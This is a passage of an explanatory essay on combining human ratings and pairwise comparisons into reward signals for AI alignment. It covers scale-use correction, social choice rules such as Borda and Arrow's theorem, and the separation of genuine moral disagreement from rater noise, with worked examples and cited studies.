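A second remedy is to ask everyone anchor questions that should have the same answer for all. Benjamin and colleagues asked 3,358 people to rate their well-being from 0 to 100, and also to rate things such as how dark a grey circle was. They used the anchor ratings to estimate how far each person shifts and stretches the scale compared with the average respondent. If raters 2 and 3 used a third of the usual range for circles, their 45 and 55 would become 35 and 65, and A would still win by 56.7 to 43.3.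 B overtakes A only if the two raters use less than a fifth of the usual range, whereas stretching their ratings to the full scale assumes they use a tenth of it.

Anchors work only if people perceive them the same way and use the scale for them as they do for the real questions. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to different kinds of question, so circles can correct only part of it. Anchors closer to the subject can also erase real disagreement. If a developer uses "steal a quarter from the store keeper" as an anchor for honesty, the correction will remove any true disagreement among raters about how dishonest it is.

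The third remedy is to fit severity or thresholds for each rater, using models from educational and psychological testing. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, using ratings of hateful comments. In this model, a rater with higher severity needs a more hateful comment before choosing a higher class. *VetScore* (2026) fitted separate thresholds for people rating how harmful claims in veterinary advice could be. The thresholds differed substantially, but the paper concludes that the raters were using the scale differently, not scoring inconsistently.

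Such models assume that all raters would rank the actions in the same order if they made no mistakes. No choice of thresholds can reconcile rater 1's preference for A with the others' preference for B, so the model has to treat somebody's view as noise. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) adds that learning thresholds for each person leaves the underlying scale undetermined, so a researcher has to fix it with a further assumption.

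Keeping only each person's ranking avoids these assumptions, but it can waste information. Wang and Shah imagine two reviewers who each score one of two papers, assigned at random, on completely unknown scales. Rankings are useless here because neither reviewer has seen both papers. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is no better than a coin toss if one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest, because the paper that went to the more generous reviewer then always wins. Choosing the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises from one half as the gap between the scores widens is always better than a coin toss if both reviewers would rank the papers correctly, though the advantage may be tiny.

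### Are comparisons a better question?

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of scale use when people answer, because no one has to choose a number, but they don't record how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that people will almost always prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. A Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often one side wins, so it would treat the two improvements as equally important. White and colleagues note that a comparison also can't record that both actions are bad.

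Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for the better answer. This took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than asking only which answer was better. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on choices, though the second model's training data included no amounts.

The evidence on whether rating takes less effort than comparing is mixed. White and colleagues had 20 people spend half an hour on each method, and the participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. However, the ratings had just two classes, and people got through more clips per minute when comparing because each comparison involved two clips. Participants found rating less demanding but liked the two methods equally. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people were not significantly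 faster with either method, and agreed with each other more when comparing.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven online experiments with 100 people each. Comparing two items was faster than scoring them in all seven, partly because one answer covered both items. It was also more accurate than ordering them by their scores. When people judged distances between cities, 17 percent of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46 percent of those derived from scores. The gap was smallest for advertising taglines, the task closest to rating values. The taglines had no correct answer, and people disagreed 29 percent of the time when comparing and 31 percent when scoring.

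Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, which suggests that comparisons might help with values too.

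Agreement between people doesn't show that each person is consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent for answers they had first called "much better" and 59 percent for those they had called "slightly better". Ratings can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that removing the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings of harm by 13 points out of 100. The paper also cites older experiments in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher rating, so choices and ratings may not measure the same preference.

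Comparisons are the safer choice for a developer who only needs to know which of two similar actions is better. Ratings are more useful when the agent must recognise that every option is bad, or weigh a small gain in honesty against a large loss of compassion. Zhao and colleagues combined the two, using comparisons to order the paintings and paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the scale. They converted the comparisons into scores with two different statistical methods, and the results differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale when using these paintings as anchors and 0.282 without them.

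## How can many people's ratings be combined into one score?

Suppose a household robot has to share a cake that one of the children baked. It could give the baker the whole cake (A), give the baker a larger slice than the others (B), or cut equal slices (C). Five people rate the three actions for fairness. To set aside the scale problem for now, assume they all use the numbers the same way.

| | A: whole cake | B: larger slice | C: equal slices |
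|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1, 2 and 3 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Raters 4 and 5 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

The raters all read the question correctly, but three think the cake belongs to the child who made it and two think that children should share equally. The rule used to combine their ratings therefore determines who gets cake.

### Five rules and three winners

The mean is the ordinary average. The median is the middle rating when all five are in order. Majority vote ranks one action above another if more than half the raters do. The Borda count uses only each person's ranking, and gives an action one point for every action that person ranked below it. Maximin scores an action by its lowest rating.

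| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 66 | 70 | C |
| Median | 100 | 70 | 50 | A |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Maximin | 0 | 60 | 50 | B |

The mean picks equal slices because raters 4 and 5 rate C 100 points above A, while the other three rate A only 50 points above C. Borda and majority vote ignore the size of these gaps. The median does too here, because raters 4 and 5 could raise their rating of A from 0 to 90 and its median would still be 100. Maximin protects whoever is most unhappy, but it lets one person who mistypes a rating veto an action that everybody else likes.

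### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train on comparisons rarely choose any of these rules. They pool everyone's comparisons and fit the Bradley-Terry model, whose full formula is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where r is an action's score and σ is the same function as in the ordinal model for ratings. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 1 means 73 percent. The model treats all disagreement as noise. When people really disagree, fitting it amounts to holding a vote, and a short derivation shows which kind.

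Let p(a,b) be the share of people who prefer a to b. Training looks for the scores that minimise the total of −p(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all pairs. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(a) leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every action a,

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a,b)

The right-hand side is a's Borda count divided by the number of raters. The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for a. If we count an action's comparison with itself as a tie, the same formula gives every action's predicted wins, and its value rises with the action's score. So ranking the actions by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

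In the cake example, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 57 percent of the time and C 63 percent of the time. Both true figures are 60 percent, so each prediction is slightly off, but the errors cancel and A's average win rate across the two contests is correct.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for reward models trained on feedback from people who disagree. The underlying equation is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results. The result holds exactly only if there are unlimited comparisons, so that the shares p(a,b) are known, and each action's score can change without affecting any other score. Every pair must also come up equally often, because otherwise wins against opponents that appear more often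 count for more. Real reward models satisfy none of these conditions fully, so "Borda" describes only what they tend towards.

Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. But a polarising answer can still win under Borda. In the cake example, giving the whole cake to the baker scored highest, even though two of five people rated it 0, and the compromise scored one point less.

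Borda can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them in the order blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, although three of the five people rank blue first.

A common step in preparing the data reverses this outcome. Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair, perhaps to remove noise, and train only on the winner. Every p(a,b) then becomes 1 or 0, and the sum in the derivation counts how many majority contests an action wins, which is Copeland's rule. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first. Training on these labels requires a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite, but the penalty doesn't change the order.

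Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda gives raters a reason to lie. If raters 4 and 5 pretend that B is their favourite, B beats A by 7 points to 6, and the other children get some cake. The mean has the same weakness. C has the highest mean when everyone rates honestly, but if raters 1, 2 and 3 claim to find equal slices completely unfair, C's mean drops from 70 to 40 and B wins.

### Near-copies

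Suppose the robot also considers two more actions, cutting equal slices a little untidily and cutting them very untidily. Everybody ranks these just below C, in that order. Adding them changes the Borda winner, even though nobody has changed how they rank the original actions.

| | A | B | C | First copy of C | Second copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points before | 6 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Points after | 12 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

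Each copy gives C five more points, because all five raters prefer C to the copy. It gives A only three more, because only three raters prefer A to equal slices of any kind. Majority vote still picks A, which beats every other action by three to two.

This matters for language models because people usually compare answers written by a model, which may produce twenty versions of one answer and two of another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to near-copies and proposed giving them less weight. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If C and its two copies each count as a third of an action, the fitted scores put A first again.

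The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers built this case to show the problem, so it provides little evidence of how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. The weights also depend on how a developer measures distance. A measure based on wording might treat buying sweets and stealing sweets as near-copies, so that each gets too little weight.

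### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The copies changed the order of A and C although nobody had changed their view of either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is hard to avoid. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out what he asked of a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
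- It produces a complete and consistent order, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers one action to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two actions depends only on how individuals order those two.

With three or more actions, the only rules that meet all four requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's preferences. Borda fails the last requirement. Majority vote fails the second. If three people rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback, along with Amartya Sen's related result that a rule meeting the first and third requirements can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own private matters.

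Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and ratings contain more information. The mean meets all four requirements if the combined order can depend on the numbers themselves. It always produces an order, it respects unanimity, nobody is a dictator, and the order of A and C depends only on how people rated A and C. The means of A and C stay at 60 and 70 however many copies of C the robot considers.

Using the sizes of ratings requires one person's 80 to be comparable with another's. Suppose raters 4 and 5 are emphatic, so that a gap of 100 on their scale reflects the same strength of feeling as a gap of 50 on everyone else's. Halving their ratings gives 0, 30 and 50 for A, B and C. The means become 60, 54 and 50, so the mean now picks A, and maximin switches from B to C. The median, majority vote and Borda still pick A. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility applies even to numerical ratings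 if each person's scale can be shifted and stretched separately without changing what it means.

Stretching everyone's ratings to fill the scale doesn't avoid this. Each person's range then depends on the best and worst actions on the list, so adding one very bad action can change the combined order of two others, which the fourth requirement forbids.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for combining comparable ratings by taking their mean rather than their minimum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that the agent acting for them ranks gambles by the expected value of some score, W, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved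 that W must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

A case with two people shows why. One outcome gives them utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Tossing a coin between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. Both are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and a certain outcome that gives them 0.5 each, so the agent must be indifferent as well:

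W(0.5, 0.5) = ½ W(1, 0) + ½ W(0, 1)

A sum satisfies this equation, but maximin doesn't, since the left side would be 0.5 and the right side 0. If the agent must also treat people alike, the weights are equal and the sum ranks outcomes as the mean does.

The main objection, which Peter Diamond made in 1967, is that the agent may have good reason not to rank gambles this way. For example, a parent with two children may have one sweet that can't be split. Giving it to the older child is as good as giving it to the younger, so by Harsanyi's assumptions, tossing a coin is exactly as good as either. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both children a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that having had a fair chance is part of the outcome, but then the children's utilities have to include it.

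The argument has a further gap when applied to ratings, because Harsanyi's utilities describe which gambles a person would accept. Somebody who rates the three ways of sharing the cake 100, 70 and 50 may never have considered whether a larger slice for certain is fairer than a coin toss between the other two. Unless the ratings reflect such choices, the theorem doesn't imply that anyone should average them.

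Some methods fall between adding and maximin. Halpern and colleagues discuss one called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities and so ranks an action worth 2 to everybody above one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. In the cake example, it gives A a score of zero and puts C ahead of B by about 1 percent.

### Ignoring a unanimous view

All the rules so far respect unanimity in the weak sense that they never rank an action above one that everybody prefers to it. A trained reward model can violate even this condition. The Borda result assumed that each action's score could be set independently of the others, but a real model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which it needs in order to score new actions.

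In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which describe each action with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and score it by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results. They showed that Bradley-Terry training and many similar methods can score one action below another even when everyone prefers the first.

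An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens. Three actions have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). A single rater weights the features 0.5 and 1, so she values the actions at 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and slightly prefers the third to the second. If we fit a Bradley-Terry model to her choices but limit the overall size of its weights, most of the loss depends on separating the first action from the other two, and only the first feature does that well. The best weights are therefore about 1.00 and 0.06, which give the third action a score of −0.09, below the second action's 0. When several people disagree, the weights stay limited without an imposed limit, because large score differences add a lot to the loss whenever some raters prefer the lower-scoring action.

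Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible models, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of fixed width. Under some further assumptions, linear models do respect unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the actions in every compared pair are equally far apart, but they may still contradict a majority. The result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which actions people compare.

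These proofs show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, counted failures in real data from groups of five people, in which each person had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 17.5 percent of the group preferences. Most of the reversed preferences were majority views, but the model also reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous ones. A new method that penalises the model directly for each reversal reduced these figures to 1.4 and 0.4 percent respectively. The researchers counted reversals among the same pairs of statements they had used to fit the model, so the improvement may be smaller on new statements.

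### What comparisons cost the average person

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 0.1 units of utility from seeing this information, and the other 20 percent gain 1 unit. The average user gains 0.12 units, but 80 percent of comparisons favor the response without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the poorer students had gained only 0.1 units, the comparisons would have been the same, but leaving the information out would have been better for the average user.

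More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify the action with the highest average utility, whereas fitting ratings with squared error recovers the average. The two approaches agree when people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every action. This isn't true of the grants, because a few people care far more than the rest.

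How bad can the loss get? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and let people choose according to their own Bradley-Terry models, with a number β for how reliably they pick the action they prefer. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

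(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, a person choosing between actions with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one more than 99 percent of the time. The formula then gives 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average. When β is large, Borda's worst case is at least roughly twice as bad as this limit. Borda does much better than that in the cake example, where its choice has a mean of 60 and the best possible mean is 70, a ratio of 1.17.

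A method called maximal lotteries reaches the limit for large β. It picks actions at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other way of picking wins more than half of the comparisons against it. With the three-way cycle above, it picks each action a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models and keeps its guarantee when the trained model must stay close to the original. Under that constraint, the worst case for ordinary reward-model training can grow exponentially with β.

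Asking each person for a second comparison could also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across a population, given some assumptions about how those preferences are structured. Ratings seem to avoid this problem, but only if they are comparable between people. Gölz and colleagues also assume comparability when they put everyone's utilities on one scale.

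### Experiments that change the rule

Few researchers have trained the same model under several aggregation rules and measured how it behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did so in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed at least slightly in 85 percent of cases.

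The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models. They trained the models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored how toxic the trained models' answers were.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
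| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The weak result from keeping only answers on which all raters agreed is poor evidence for this, because that method discards 85 percent of the answers and leaves only about 260 to learn from. Keeping every rating provides more data, with 5,475 ratings against at most 1,761 labels for the mean. The fairest comparison is between the mean, the majority vote and the first rater, which can each supply about one label per answer. Of these, the mean did clearly best, and the majority vote was barely better than the first rater alone. Three raters choosing among five classes often produce no majority, so the gap between the mean and the majority vote might narrow with more raters or fewer classes.

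Keeping every rating also combines them, because each trained model still ends up with one way of behaving. This may be why keeping every rating did about as well as taking the mean. Lower toxicity is only one standard of success, and it doesn't measure whether the people who lost the vote would accept the result.

Combining judges' scores can make training worse. *EvoLM* (2026) compared ways of combining scores from five small language models acting as judges, including averaging and majority voting. The models trained on combined scores reached 66.2 to 67.7 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 69.3 percent for the model trained on a single judge's scores. The paper suggests that the judges used their scales differently, which made the combined signal less clear. Human raters might also use scales differently, but these judges were language models scoring the quality of answers,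 so the result may not apply to people who disagree about values.

Picking a single winner can also make a group look more divided than it is. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether answers to 107 locally relevant questions were acceptable. Three raters judged the three answers to each question and could accept any number of them. For 79 percent of the questions, at least two answers had majority support. The answers in the third position won only 14 questions but had majority support in 73.

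Tie-breaking may explain part of that contrast, since ties are common with three raters. The first-position answers won the most questions, 57, although the second-position answers received more acceptances overall. A reward model could still give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores. The policy would stop giving the runner-up only if a developer trained it on the winner alone, or optimized it so strongly for high scores that it always chose the answer with a slightly higher score.

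## What is lost when ratings are averaged?

Every rule for combining ratings replaces many numbers with one. Suppose a household robot waters the plants in the afternoon instead of the morning, and everyone rates this 50 for morality. The robot also tells a child that her dead hamster has gone to live on a farm. Half the raters give this 90 because it spares the child's feelings, and half give it 10 because it is a lie. Both actions average 50, so a robot trained on the averages will treat them as equally good.

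The raters would probably want the robot to treat the two actions differently. Nobody minds when it waters the plants, but half of the raters think the lie is badly wrong. The standard deviation of the ratings is 0 for the watering and 40 for the lie. A robot that had learned the standard deviation as well as the average could have asked the child's parents before telling the lie.

### The parts of a rating

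A standard deviation of 40 doesn't prove that people hold different moral views. They may also use the scale differently or answer carelessly. To tell these apart, researchers split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + action + leniency + particular view + noise

The action part is how far the action's average rating is above or below the average of all ratings. Leniency is how much higher or lower a rater scores actions in general than other raters do. The particular view is how far a rater's score for this one action differs from other raters' scores, after allowing for leniency. Noise is whatever would change if the same person rated the same action again.

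Suppose all ratings of all actions average 45. The lie averages 50, so its action part is +5. One rater tends to give scores 10 points higher than other people, but she objects strongly to lying to children (−35) and moved the slider slightly too far (−5). Her rating is 45 + 5 + 10 − 35 − 5 = 20.

If everyone rates every action, a researcher can estimate the action part by averaging across people and each person's leniency by averaging across actions. Leniency may reflect only how a person uses the scale, so *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* counts only the particular view as a personal difference.

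Subtracting the known parts from the rating of 20 leaves −40. The researcher can't tell whether this is a view of −35 and noise of −5, or no particular view and noise of −40. Only a second rating can help separate view from noise. If the rater gives the lie a 28 the second time, the 8-point change must be noise, because the other parts haven't changed.

When many people rate the same action twice, the differences between each person's two ratings can be used to estimate the noise. Each difference contains independent noise from both ratings, so the variance of the differences (the standard deviation squared) is twice the variance of the noise. Suppose the leftovers have a variance of 625 and the differences have a variance of 500. Then noise accounts for 250 of the 625 and particular views for the other 375. The method assumes that people's views stay the same between the two ratings and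 that they don't remember their earlier answers. Remembering them would make the noise look too small.

The people who rated the lie might have been undecided, with each choosing 90 or 10 more or less at random. In that case, a second round would also produce about half 90s and half 10s, but many people would switch their ratings. A single round of ratings looks the same whether the raters are guessing or firmly divided.

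### Why more raters don't help

Collecting more ratings makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement among raters. If the ratings of an action have a standard deviation of 25 and 20 people rate it, the standard error of the average is 25/√20, or 5.6 points. This is roughly how far the average is likely to be from the average of an unlimited number of similar raters. With 2,000 raters, the standard error falls to 0.56, but the standard deviation stays at about 25.

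Leniency can make even the average less precise than this formula suggests if different people rate different actions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters a reliable statistical test needs. For one measure of error on DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 when the calculation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

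### PluriHarms

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested how much better a model predicts people's ratings when it learns from individuals instead of averages. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests, which gave 15,000 ratings. For each request, people imagined an AI assistant giving a helpful answer and rated how harmful this would be, from 0 (for example, a question about the weather) to 100 (for example, a request for help trafficking children).

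Wynn and colleagues took their fifty actions from material that others had selected for agreement. Li and colleagues selected for disagreement instead. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and used a search algorithm to pick 150. Nearly two thirds of these came from the three middle levels of harm. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Their results therefore apply to borderline requests, and people would disagree less about the requests a chatbot gets on a typical day.

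The researchers first tried to explain the ratings statistically. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or danger to children, explained 27.3 percent of the variance. The raters' traits, such as age, education, politics and moral values, explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits. For instance, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. A model with both kinds of information explained about 30 percent.

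Individuals may still differ in ways that these traits do not reveal. Two people of the same age, education and politics can disagree about the question on self-harm, for example. The remaining 70 percent includes such differences, along with noise and anything about the requests that the features missed. Since each person rated each request only once, there is no way to tell how much of it reflects individual views.

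Li and colleagues then randomly chose 100 requests as examples and held out the other 50. They asked GPT-4.1 to predict each person's ratings of the held-out requests, and measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.263 |
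| The group's average ratings of 100 requests | 0.254 |
| A written profile of the person's values, based on 100 of their ratings | 0.233 |
| 100 of the person's own ratings | 0.196 |

A person's own ratings reduced the error from about 25 points out of 100 to about 20. They also helped every other model tested with and without them, including GPT-5, whose error was 0.195. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

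The written profile did worse than the ratings it was meant to summarize. A summary such as "values personal freedom" doesn't specify how the person would rate a particular question about drugs or weapons.

The gap between 0.254 and 0.196 doesn't directly measure what averaging loses, because GPT-4.1 had to predict the group's view of each new request. Some of the 0.254 therefore comes from poor predictions rather than differences between people. Comparing each person's ratings with the group's actual averages for the 50 requests would separate the two.

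Some of the gain may also come from adjusting for how leniently each person rates. If a person rates everything 15 points lower than average, 100 examples make this obvious, and the model can lower all its predictions without learning anything about the person's values. The researchers did not test a simpler method that makes only this correction. But leniency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Given only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, the model did better with ratings of requests similar to the new one than with randomly chosen ratings. Random ratings should reveal leniency at least as well, so the model probably learned something about the person's particular views from the similar requests. With group averages, the choice of examples made no consistent difference.

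The improvement is also expensive. The median session, which included a questionnaire, lasted 65 minutes, which costs about 16 dollars a person at 15 dollars an hour. Few people would rate 100 requests before using a chatbot, so many methods of fitting a reward model to one person also use information from other raters.

### Hateful or merely offensive?

Majority voting also discards disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies its effects in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half the posts. In the test set, 42.6 percent of the disputed posts were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

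The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from the majority's label, and the second from the share of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

| Training | Accuracy when raters agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive |
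|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Share of raters | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate outputs | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

The confidence figures show most clearly what majority voting loses. Majority labels don't show when raters disagreed about a post, so a model trained on them is more confident in its mistakes on such posts. A moderator might look more closely at a post if the model's confidence were 50 percent, but let the model decide at 71 percent.

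The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a 2–1 vote decides the "correct" answer for a disputed post. Suppose 60 percent of all possible raters would call a post hateful and 40 percent would call it offensive. When three raters split 2–1 on such a post, the majority will say "hateful" only 60 percent of the time. A model that always predicted the wider population's majority view would therefore score 60 percent on these posts, only slightly more than these models did.

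The study was also a weak test of the separate outputs, because it averaged them at the end. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging removes much of the disagreement the outputs were meant to preserve. Their results don't show how well the model would have predicted each rater's own labels.

HateXplain includes the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels, which can help show whether they disagreed about where hatred begins or some of them misread the posts. In 58 percent of pairs who disagreed over "hate speech" and "offensive", both raters highlighted at least half of the words that either one highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This makes careless reading a less likely general explanation, but it doesn't show that the same raters would choose the same labels a week later. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that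 three raters per post are too few to separate real disagreement from noise, since one person's mistake can produce a 2–1 vote.

### Do people agree with themselves?

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) provides some of the repeat ratings that these studies lack. In six dilemmas, 288 people rated on a seven-point scale whether somebody should sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed. On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed, and 14 percent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

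The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. If the ratings are equally spread out both times, this is the share of the variance between people that is stable, and the remaining third or so is noise. Most participants returned for a third session, and the correlation between the second and third sessions was 0.74, which would put the noise at about a quarter. The stable share includes leniency as well as particular views, so particular views account for less of the variance than these figures might suggest.

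Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also checked whether people changed their ratings because they had reconsidered. If so, the new ratings should have lasted, but people who changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about 17 percent of the changes.

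Choices are similarly unstable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, hidden among other pairs. When nearly everybody favoured the same patient, people repeated their usual choice more than 99 percent of the time. On three disputed pairs, 12 to 14 percent of answers went against the person's own usual choice.

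These figures can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement came from unstable answers. On the most evenly divided pair, 53 percent of answers favoured one patient, so two randomly chosen people would disagree about half the time. Based on the average participant's stability and how much it varied between participants, the same person asked twice would give different answers about 19 percent of the time. Instability therefore accounted for nearly two fifths of the disagreement on this pair, and a slightly larger share on the other two pairs.

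Another comparison in the paper makes people look much less consistent, but it probably understates how much more they agree with themselves than with others. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each session and used it to predict the person's choices for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80 percent of the time, while models of different people agreed about 74 percent of the time. The single-session models had more random error because each was fitted to only 60 choices, whereas the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions. Even simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule reached only about 88 percent agreement between sessions.

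Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. Answers were less stable when the patients were nearly equal by the person's own standards. This complicates training a reward model, because close calls are also the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

The two studies suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of the disagreement on hard moral questions is unstable, so most of it is probably more than noise. Both studies used life-and-death cases with participants from the United States or Britain, so the unstable share could be quite different for everyday actions, and it will vary from one value to another.

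Other tasks can produce much more error. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective texts were and later scored 250 of them again. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own earlier scores. This suggests that much of their original disagreement was not a lasting difference of opinion. However, the 250 texts included some on which they had disagreed by more than 50 points, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink when texts are scored again, even if nobody has become more accurate.

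A stable disagreement can also come from an unclear question rather than from different values. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One person may answer 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Each would probably give the same answer again, so someone relying on repeat ratings would class the difference as a particular view, even though a clearer question would remove it.

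### Reward models that keep the spread

An ordinary reward model gives the lie about the hamster a single score, while a distributional reward model estimates how likely each possible score is. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 as distributional preference learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later versions.

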